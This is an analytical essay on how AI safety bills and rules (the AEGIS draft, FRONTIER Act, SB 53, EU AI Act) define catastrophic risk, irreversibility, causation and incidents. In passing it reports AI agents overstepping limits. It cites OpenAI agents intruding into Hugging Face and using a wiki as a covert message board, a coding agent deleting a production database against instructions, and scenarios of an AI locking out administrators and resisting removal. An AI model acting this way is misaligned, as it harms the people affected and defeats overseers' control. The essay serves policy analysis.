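In October 2026 Politico published the draft AEGIS bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model's release or use. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed one of California's two thresholds, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

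Critics objected that the draft would miss most of the harm AI does now. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold, and that AI-powered fraud would fall outside the draft's categories. Lowering the threshold would help only with the first problem. The law firm Baker Botts observed in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

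In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi applied the threshold to the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face. He argued that the intrusion would have triggered nothing, although any reasonable person would accept that OpenAI should have had to report it. This objection applies more strongly to blocking than to reporting, because the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team.

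Cimino also answered criticism of the threshold itself in his statement, which thezvi quotes. He wrote that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law and that it "does not absolve companies of liability" or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

Cimino is right that the threshold does not affect liability. If the hospital agent killed six people instead of 60, their families could still sue, and the careless developer in version C could still owe them damages. But the critics were asking who could stop the agent beforehand, and a lawsuit mostly comes afterwards. The number comes from California's SB 53, but its use there doesn't show that it suits the new purpose. A high threshold in SB 53 means companies publish less about smaller risks, while in the AEGIS draft it means Commerce cannot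 use this power against those risks at all.

Suppose an evaluator warned Commerce that the hospital agent tended to shut down systems it should leave running, and estimated that a shutdown would kill or seriously injure 20 people. Commerce could not obtain an order, even if the developer had ignored the same warning, as it did in version B. If the estimate were 60 people, Commerce would still have to show that the danger was imminent and came from one of the three listed sources.

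Anthropic argues that the test should be demanding because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models from June 12 to June 30, 2026. It also notes that Anthropic is among the companies its draft would regulate. Thezvi takes the potential for abuse seriously but thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent.

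Much of the anger was about other parts of the draft. Stanciuc reports complaints that outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence and that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline for legislation. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that it would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied, and states could set stricter rules. With a test based on capabilities and safeguards, Commerce wouldn't have to predict a death toll, but somebody would still need to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough.

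### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

In July, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced a competing bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as SB 53 but defines incidents more broadly. Loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so is unauthorized access to its numerical parameters. If a technician restored the hospital network before any patient was harmed, SB 53's loss-of-control category wouldn't apply, but the FRONTIER Act's could.

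The FRONTIER Act would also make a model easier to stop. Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination, followed by a 90-day final order that could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer could then challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Under the AEGIS draft, Commerce would have to win in court before it could stop a model. Both proposals would require an imminent risk above the same threshold, but while a court deliberates, AEGIS would leave the public exposed to that risk, and FRONTIER would keep the developer from using its model.

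*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the Act's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risks. These include the standard for outside verification, which is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Smaller harms don't count in that comparison, so a model that seemed likely to cause many separate accidents, each killing a few people, could pass if its chance of causing a single large disaster was low.

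The bill's future is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors in mid-November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December 1 Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws less strict than its own rules and require more incident reporting. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January must start again.

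In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. A duty of care concerns the developer's conduct, so it could distinguish the careless developer in version C from the careful one in version D. It would still need a definition of catastrophic risk, and the senators had published no text by mid-September. The News reported in October that they had drafted a bill, but did not give a threshold.

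## Irreversibility: when harm cannot be undone

Suppose the hospital shutdown could end in two ways. In one, the hospitals replace their damaged equipment, restore their records from a backup and run normally within a month. In the other, the agent has also erased the backups, and doctors never recover the medical histories of two million patients. If 60 people die and the damage totals $1.4 billion in both cases, both cross California's thresholds by the same margin, even though the second is worse because part of the loss is permanent.

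A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take a very long time or be prohibitively expensive. The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Deleting a single photograph can be an irreversible loss, while world population recovered from the two world wars and the Spanish flu, which barely show on a graph of it over the last century.

### Permanent loss in definitions of existential risk

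Researchers who study threats to humanity's whole future give permanence the most weight. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that destruction.

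None of these definitions mentions intent. They cover both a tyrant enslaving everyone forever and a software fault permanently ending civilization. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an AI system could contribute to such an outcome even if no one, including the AI itself, was hostile.

Extinction isn't required either. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without humans, a world where civilization has collapsed for good, or a world with civilization intact but stuck in a terrible form. Scholars haven't agreed on a precise definition, but most include more than extinction, according to Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*

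Bostrom uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to show why permanence matters. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. With a population of about 8 billion, the first war kills 7.9 billion people and the second kills only 80 million more. Yet Parfit thought the last 1% of deaths would be a much greater loss than the first 99%, because they would also end all future human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

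How bad extinction would be depends largely on whether a life that never begins counts as a loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that extinction is enormously bad if you add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. But people who doubt that extinction would be so bad may still regard a permanent global dictatorship as a catastrophe, since its victims would exist.

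Bostrom grades risks by scope (who is affected) and severity (how badly). He includes permanence in scope, whose highest grade covers almost all future generations, rather than giving it a separate axis. Greaves gives a deliberately unrealistic case that shows why a separate condition for permanence might be useful. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The total loss could be as large as that from extinction, yet it wouldn't be permanent. She suggests that a definition could require permanence to exclude such cases, because the realistic dangers all involve lasting losses.

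### Two senses of irreversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written about irreversible harm in environmental law, distinguishes two senses of "irreversible". In the first, a decision is irreversible if it closes off options the decision-maker might later want. In the second, a loss is irreversible if nothing can replace what was lost, as when a species dies out.

A hospital that spends its whole budget on a computer system has made an irreversible decision in the first sense, but it has lost only money, which other money can fully replace. A patient's death is an irreversible loss in the second sense, regardless of what options the hospital still has.

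Irreversibility isn't always a reason for caution, because caution can also cause irreversible losses. A company can't recover what it spends on a safety measure that turns out to be unnecessary. When patients die while a regulator delays a useful medical AI agent, their deaths are as irreversible as deaths that an agent causes.

### The value of being able to stop

Economists can put a monetary value on irreversibility in the first sense. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions about whether to develop a natural area and showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

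Their reasoning also applies to a simple invented example. A developer is deciding whether to deploy an agent in hospitals. Deployment earns 10 now. After that, the agent has a 0.8 probability of being safe and earning another 30, and a 0.2 probability of being dangerous and causing harm of 20 per period for five periods. Outside testers will find out which it is after one period, whether or not the developer has deployed it.

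| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way to stop | 10 + (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 100) | 14 |
| Deploy with the ability to stop after one period | 10 + (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 20) | 30 |
| Wait one period, then deploy only if the agent is safe | 0.8 × 30 | 24 |

Waiting is worth 24, which is 10 more than deploying the unstoppable agent now. A developer who asked only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms would still deploy it, since 14 is more than zero. If the testers were going to learn nothing, waiting would lose the first 10 and be worth only 4, so their information is worth 20. Economists call this the quasi-option value. A developer who has already released an unstoppable agent gets none of it, because the information arrives too late to use.

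If the off switch always works, the ability to stop is worth 16 and makes deployment better than waiting. If it works with probability *q*, deployment is worth 14 + 16*q*, which is more than the 24 from waiting only if *q* is above 0.625. An off switch that fails half the time would therefore not justify deployment.

The example also depends on two assumptions that people disagree about in practice. The first is that the chance of danger is 20%. If it were below 10%, even the unstoppable agent would be worth deploying immediately. The second is that testers can discover the danger without deployment. If the agent's faults appear only in real hospitals, testers learn nothing by waiting, and it may be better to run a small trial in one hospital with staff ready to switch the agent off.

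This reasoning favours emergency powers that are easy to reverse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could lift a 45-day provisional order if it proved to be a mistake, whereas a developer can't recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. A mistaken order could still cause deaths if the model was doing useful medical work, so the comparison doesn't always favour stopping.

The calculation also doesn't capture Sunstein's second sense of irreversibility, because it subtracts harm from revenue as if they were interchangeable. If the agent causes patients' deaths in the first period, stopping it prevents further deaths but doesn't bring anyone back, and many people would object to offsetting those deaths with the developer's earnings.

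### Irreversibility in AI rules

The EU AI Act uses the word in its definition of a "serious incident", which is an event definition. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
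- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the infrastructure category requires irreversibility, and it also requires seriousness. Suppose the agent shuts down the hospital network overnight, ambulances take patients elsewhere, and a technician restores everything by morning with nobody hurt and nothing damaged. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this. It would also exclude most power cuts, since engineers nearly always restore power. The category makes more sense if "irreversible" can describe a disruption's lasting consequences, such as lost medical records, as well as a service that never resumes.

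The Act's reporting deadlines make the problem worse. A provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days if someone has died, but only two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The shortest deadline applies to the category that may take longest to confirm. Two days after the hospital shutdown, engineers might still be checking whether the backups work. But the Act allows an incomplete initial report, so a cautious provider could report the disruption and determine later whether it is permanent.

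California's SB 53 does not require harm to be permanent to count as catastrophic. Meta's 2025 framework describes catastrophic outcomes as "potentially irreversible", which is a very weak condition because almost any large harm might turn out to be permanent. Such vague wording is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

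Stelling and colleagues also explain why these documents should address irreversibility. Other dangerous industries became safer gradually by learning from their accidents. If an AI accident does irreversible or worldwide harm, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson, so companies need to specify their precautions in advance.

### Stopping a harm is different from undoing it

Definitions of losing control of an AI system also differ on permanence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control".

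Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compare these definitions and propose grading loss of control by severity and persistence. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then distinguished three grades:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion, which is a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation.
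- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

One of the bounded scenarios resembles the hospital case. An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. At the time, there is no clear path to regaining control, but people eventually take the affected systems offline and regain it. The AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

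Stix and colleagues define persistence as how difficult it is to stop an AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. This differs from irreversibility, which concerns whether the damage can be repaired. They compare interrupting the process to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. One of their examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. They classify it as a deviation, partly because regaining control was simple. Without a backup, the company would have lost its data permanently, but the persistence would have been just as low.

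Their measurements can't separate persistence from severity either. They had no good data on how long each scenario would last, so they used the same estimate of economic cost for both. They argue that harms which take longer to interrupt generally cost more, and that the two measures are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. But because each scenario gets the same score on both axes, the graph can't show a harm that is severe but brief.

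On the logarithmic scale, where $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100, the hospital case's $1.4 billion in property damage scores 62, on the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control. Adding the 60 deaths, at the US Department of Transportation's value per death, brings the cost to about $2.2 billion and the score to 63, which makes it bounded. The difficulty is that the case would score 63 for persistence whether a technician took an hour or a year to stop the agent.

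### Permanent for whom, and who can tell?

Every death is irreversible, so requiring irreversible harm of any kind would add nothing to a definition of catastrophe that already has a death threshold. A drafter has to specify *what* must be beyond recovery. For Bostrom and Ord it is humanity's potential, and in one category of the EU's definition it is the operation of critical infrastructure. In the hospital case, the 60 patients die in both endings, but only the second might permanently damage the hospitals' ability to treat everyone else.

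Whether a loss is permanent also depends on who is left to repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one of them leaves knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild intact. They express this as a product. The probability of a catastrophe that ends in a permanent existential outcome is *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding every such outcome once it has happened. (They count permanent outcomes that don't involve a catastrophe separately.)

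For example, if the chance of a catastrophe (*p*) were 2% and the chance of recovering from one (*Q*) were 95%, the risk of a permanent outcome would be 0.1%. Halving *p* would halve that risk, as would raising *Q* to 97.5% through better preparation for recovery. *Q* can be misleading on its own. If a regulator prevented half of the catastrophes, but only ones that people would have recovered from, *p* would fall to 1% and *Q* to 90%, while the risk of a permanent outcome would stay at 0.1%.

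The hardest problem is that people may have to make a decision before they know whether a loss is permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else reasonably keeps hoping it will fall. In her opposite case, a dictatorship has about a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. If humanity's "potential" means the best future still possible, that small chance leaves humanity's potential intact and the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, a conclusion she thinks is wrong.

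Her preferred approach replaces permanence with expected value. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. Suppose a free future is worth 100, dictatorship and extinction are both worth nothing, and humanity has an 80% chance of staying free. The expected value is 80. If a dictator then takes over and the chance of a free future drops to 1%, the expected value falls to 1, a loss of nearly 99%. The takeover is an existential catastrophe on the evidence available at the time, even if rebels overthrow the regime ten years later.

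A regulator could adapt this approach by asking whether recovery is unlikely on present evidence. That suits a risk definition, which has to apply before the harm occurs. For an event definition, a time limit would be easier to apply. For example, a disruption might count if hospitals hadn't resumed normal service within 30 days. But a time limit measures duration, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating failure to recover by a particular date as proof that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that harm is permanent needs to explain what would continue to prevent recovery. Bostrom accepts that this requirement applies even to the complete collapse of global civilization, which he thinks people might well rebuild.

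### What permanence adds to blame

The permanence of a loss is poor evidence of what the developer intended. In version D, the careful developer's agent might erase every backup. In version A, the hospitals might have good enough backups to undo the malicious developer's attack within an afternoon. If punishment depended on how permanent the damage was, it would depend partly on how well the hospitals had protected their data.

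The permanence that a developer could foresee at release is much more relevant. Recklessness involves a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk, and whether a risk is justifiable depends on what might be lost. Suppose the developer in version B had been warned only that the agent might interrupt appointments for an hour. The agent's benefits could have justified releasing it. The same benefits would be a much weaker justification if the developer had been warned that the agent might erase patients' records along with the backups. The developer in version C, who noticed no risk, should likewise have checked more carefully for permanent harm than for a brief outage.

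A developer may also be at fault for giving up the ability to stop the agent. In the example above, that ability was worth 16. Suppose a developer knew this, could have added a reliable off switch for 2, and released the agent without one. That developer took an unjustified risk with other people's lives, even in the 80% of cases where the agent turns out to be safe.

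## Causation and what counts as one incident

Many people contribute to any disaster. In the hospital case, they include the developer, the managers who bought the agent, the technician who gave it a task and even the company that made the developer's chips. A definition without an intent test can narrow this list only through the words that connect the AI model to the harm, so small differences in those words matter a lot.

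Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had the strictest wording on causation. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the policy's definition of a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The EU AI Act covers an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm.

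### Three causal tests applied to one weapon

Suppose a man builds a chemical weapon and kills 5,000 people with it. He found half the information in textbooks and got the rest from a model.

Lawyers call the second part of Anthropic's wording a but-for test, under which the model is a cause if the deaths would not have happened without it. How much the textbooks contributed doesn't affect the result. If the attacker needed both the model and the textbooks, each was a but-for cause. If he could have hired a chemist to supply what the model did, the attack might well have happened anyway, and the model fails the test.

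"Directly" is harder to apply. A person made the weapon and released it, so in ordinary language the model caused the deaths indirectly. But the same policy listed deliberate misuse, including weapons, as one of two main sources of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic can't have meant to exclude every case where a human attacker acts between the model and the harm.

But-for tests are also known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither fire was necessary. Similarly, if two companies' chatbots would each have given the attacker the missing half, each company could truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its model.

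California's wording avoids this problem, because a contribution can be material without being necessary. A model that supplied half of what the attacker needed would very likely qualify, even if he could have gotten the same help from a chemist. But the statute doesn't define "materially", so it is unclear whether a tenth of the information would be enough. For weapons, the statute also requires "expert-level assistance", which excludes a model that only explained the elementary half.

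The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the EU's "directly or indirectly", the broadest-looking wording, as a but-for test with two allowances. It is enough that the harm would *probably* not have occurred without the system, and the test applies to the harm "in its concrete form". If the chemist would have needed another three months without the model, the later attack would have killed different people on a different day, so the harm in its concrete form still depended on the model. The test can also be met when a person acts between the system and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

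The draft covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. General-purpose models fall under a separate reporting duty, so for a chatbot the draft is only a guide to how the Commission understands the phrase.

| What the model supplied | Anthropic, 2023 | SB 53 | EU AI Act, as the draft reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information he couldn't have found elsewhere | Met, if "directly" allows for a human attacker | Met, if the help was expert-level | Met |
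| Information a chemist could have supplied three months later | Probably not met | Probably met | Probably met, since a later attack is a different harm |
| Only what was already in textbooks | Not met, unless he would never have opened them | Excluded | Met only if he wouldn't have used the textbooks |

Nobody knows what would have happened without the model, so a but-for test has to rely on probability. Suppose 10 in 100 such attackers would succeed with textbooks alone and 40 in 100 would succeed with the model's help. If everyone who would succeed with textbooks would also succeed with the model, 30 of the 40 successes depend on it. Any particular successful attack then has a 75% chance of having depended on the model, so it probably would not have succeeded otherwise. If 25 in 100 would succeed with textbooks alone, that chance falls to 15 in 40, or 37.5%, and no individual attack meets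 the test, even though the model adds 15 successful attacks for every 100 attempts. A but-for test is therefore a poor way to decide which risks need precautions before release, although it may be a reasonable way to classify a single attack afterwards.

### Information anyone could find

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exemption to meet objections from the bill's opponents. The exemption fits the advice of the state's expert working group, which recommended focusing on marginal risk, the danger that models add beyond what older technology, such as search engines, already poses.

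In the weapon case, the exclusion means that a developer can ignore whatever its model merely repeated from textbooks. The case is harder when the model adds no new facts but collects public ones from 200 papers, orders them into a plan that isn't public, and corrects the attacker's mistakes. The committee's analysis treats this synthesis as the new danger. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a model can combine the information and guide the user through making a pathogen. That suggests a court should compare the whole plan, rather than each sentence, with what is public.

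The exclusion has two limits. It applies only to information, so it wouldn't help the developer of an agent that ordered the chemicals or ran the laboratory equipment. The public source must also be something "other than a foundation model", so a company can't defend its model by showing that competitors' models give the same answer. This second limit avoids the problem of the two fires.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with the same problem by using a fixed date as a baseline. The current version no longer uses the 2023 definition of "catastrophic risk", and a footnote gives the term its plain meaning rather than any statutory one. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world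 with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would look harmless compared with last month's, even as the total danger rose.

### One failure or thirty

SB 53 counts only the harm from "a single incident", but AGORA's copy of the statute doesn't define that phrase. Suppose 30 logistics companies use the same agent. Over two months it evades its users' control at one company after another and destroys $50 million of property at each, without hurting anyone. The total damage is $1.5 billion, which exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but the damage at each company is far below it. The law could therefore treat this as a catastrophe only if the 30 failures count as a single incident.

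Counting by event gives 30 incidents and no catastrophe. The act's wording partly supports this count, because it describes an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and the agent did it 30 times. Counting by cause gives one incident, because the same flaw caused every failure. A court might prefer this reading because the act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The case for one incident would be stronger if each failure had set off the next, for example, if one company's corrupted orders had crashed its supplier's system.

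Insurers have fought over the same question. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center counted as one occurrence or two, and juries reached different answers for different insurers.

AI agents make incidents harder to count because so many copies can act at once. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for developers, DseWiki, as a message board from May 11 to July 2. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. This activity could count as one incident, 3,103 or 14,666. The count matters little for the incident report that OpenAI sent the European Commission. But if each agent had done $500,000 of damage, it would matter a great deal whether this was one incident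 with about $1.55 billion of damage or 3,103 incidents with $500,000 each.

The counting rule also affects what California finds out. If the 30 failures count as separate incidents, the developer might not have to report any of them, since nobody was hurt, and the state could lack the information it needs to notice that they were linked.

The OECD and EU definitions depend less on how incidents are counted. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The AI Act's definition refers to a single incident, but it has no billion-dollar threshold, so each $50 million loss could count as serious harm to property on its own. The Act also has a category for a "widespread infringement", which can link breaches of EU law that share common features, happen at the same time and come from the same operator in at least three member states. Under the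 Commission's draft, the breaches must be simultaneous, so failures spread over two months might not qualify.

### Harms with no single incident

Some harms would fall outside SB 53's definition even if courts read it broadly. Kasirzadeh points out that a family of models could together cause a catastrophe even though each model is below the threshold. An attacker might use one model to find a weakness and another to write the code that exploits it. The committee's analysis mentions an exercise at MIT in which students used several chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In such a case, a developer that tests its model in isolation could honestly report a low risk.

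Harm can also come from how systems interact. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes multi-agent risks that nobody can trace to one agent, and tightly connected systems in which small failures combine unpredictably. In a highly optimised supply chain, for instance, a minor disruption could feed back on itself until the whole chain collapsed. SB 53 would probably treat the collapse as a single incident, but it might be impossible to show that any one model materially contributed.

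Ord regards an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative one alongside it, in which many smaller harms, such as misinformation, privacy violations and economic disruption, gradually weaken society's ability to recover from shocks. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

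Under the accumulative hypothesis there is a triggering event, but investigating it would be misleading because it might not involve AI. The final shock might be a drought, for example. A but-for test would correctly identify the drought as a cause, along with each earlier harm without which society would have coped, but nobody could realistically say which harms those were. The hypothesis is also hard for regulators to apply because Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds are, which makes it hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with many ordinary problems.

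Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a triggering event. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems replace people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People could permanently lose their influence over the future even if every step was legal and profitable and no AI system tried to seize power. The loss would result from many actors responding to competition, with no single culprit.

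Removing the words "single incident" from SB 53 wouldn't make the law cover gradual disempowerment, because there might be no deaths or property damage to add up. National income could even rise while it happened. A definition that covered gradual disempowerment would have to measure a different effect, such as how far people can still change what their institutions do.

### Why keep the requirement?

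The best reason to keep the single-incident requirement is that any popular product will unavoidably cause a very large number of small harms. If a model's assorted mistakes cost its 100 million users an average of $10 each per year, the annual total is $1 billion. Without some limit on adding harms together, every successful model would count as catastrophic, and the term would no longer be reserved for anything unusual.

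The requirement also makes a developer's duties more definite. A company can examine how its agent might shut down a hospital network and test precautions against that, but it can't do much with an instruction to prevent every harm its model might contribute to, along with everyone else's models, over 20 years. A single incident also gives investigators a place and time to start from and a reasonable chance of finding out who did what.

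These are good arguments for having a limit, but they don't justify leaving it undefined. A legislature could count losses as one incident if they arise from the same flaw in the same developer's model within 12 months. The 30 logistics failures would count as one incident, while the $10 mistakes wouldn't if they had unrelated causes. If a single flaw cost 100 million people $10 each, those losses would count as one incident, which seems right. The developer would still know what to look for, and attribution would be no harder, since the shared flaw connects the losses.

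The arguments are much stronger for harms that build up across many companies, because a duty is of little use if no single company can perform it. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, saying that it no longer promises to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do, because the overall risk depends on several developers. That reasoning is convenient for a company, and every competitor could use it too, but it suggests that someone other than the developers has to monitor the total risk.

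A government could keep the single-incident rule for duties and penalties but drop it for monitoring, where uncertainty about causes is more acceptable than it is when imposing a fine. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and tracing complex causal chains, though she warns against relying on such simulations as the only safeguard.

### Dividing responsibility among several actors

Even when there is clearly one incident, the causal tests may identify several responsible parties. Suppose that in the hospital case, the hospital company (the deployer) gave the agent administrator access to the whole network. A technician (the user) told it to remove anything unused and didn't check its plan. The firm that owned the servers had no standby system. The last column of the table gives invented estimates of how many of the 60 deaths each party could have prevented.

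| Actor | What it could have done differently | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Corrected the agent's tendency to shut systems down | 60 |
| Deployer | Restricted the agent's access | 60 |
| User | Checked the plan before approving it | 60 |
| Infrastructure owner | Kept a standby system | 45 |

The column adds up to 225, although only 60 people died. All four are but-for causes of at least some deaths, so causation is a reason to investigate each of them, but it doesn't determine how to divide the blame. If the developer wanted the disaster, as in version A, most people would blame it far more than the other three. In version D, where the developer took all reasonable care, it might deserve less blame than the hospital company, which could have restricted the agent's access in an afternoon.

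It is better to divide responsibility by what each party knew and controlled. The developer can correct a flaw once for every customer. The hospital company knows which systems keep patients alive, but the developer may not. The technician controls one task and probably relies on what the others have told him. The infrastructure owner can limit the damage from any failure, including failures unrelated to AI.

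Neither California nor the EU divides responsibility this way when deciding who must report. SB 53 places its duties only on developers, although members of the public can submit reports. Under the EU draft, the provider, usually the developer, reports incidents involving high-risk systems, but the European Commission would exclude incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If the technician's instruction was such an error, the provider might not have to report 60 deaths. That is a poor result for a rule meant to give early warning, because the agent's dangerous tendency would remain for the next technician. It would be safer to require the report first and decide afterwards whose error it was.

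Deciding that requires evidence, and the developer usually holds most of it. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft includes modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools among its examples of changes to consider. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice requires incident reports to describe the chain of events and the model's involvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In the hospital case, that report should show whether the agent misunderstood the technician's instruction or did what he asked.

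## Mental states hidden inside effects-based definitions

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on questions like whether the hospital agent misunderstood its technician, even though these sound like questions about fault, which an effects-based definition should be able to leave for later. The definition omits what the developer intended, but it covers only "foreseeable" risks, and two of its three categories of model conduct use concepts that normally apply to a mind, whether the developer's, the user's or, in some sense, the model's.

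### Foreseeable by whom?

A court can test foreseeability subjectively, by asking what a particular person actually foresaw, or objectively, by asking what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, even if the actual person never thought about it. SB 53 doesn't specify whose foresight counts in the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", but a court would very likely apply the objective test, since "foreseeable" describes what somebody could foresee.

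Criminal law usually avoids objective tests for the most serious crimes. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes an exception from 1961, when Britain's highest court held that a person intends whatever a reasonable person would expect to follow from the act. English law soon abandoned that rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

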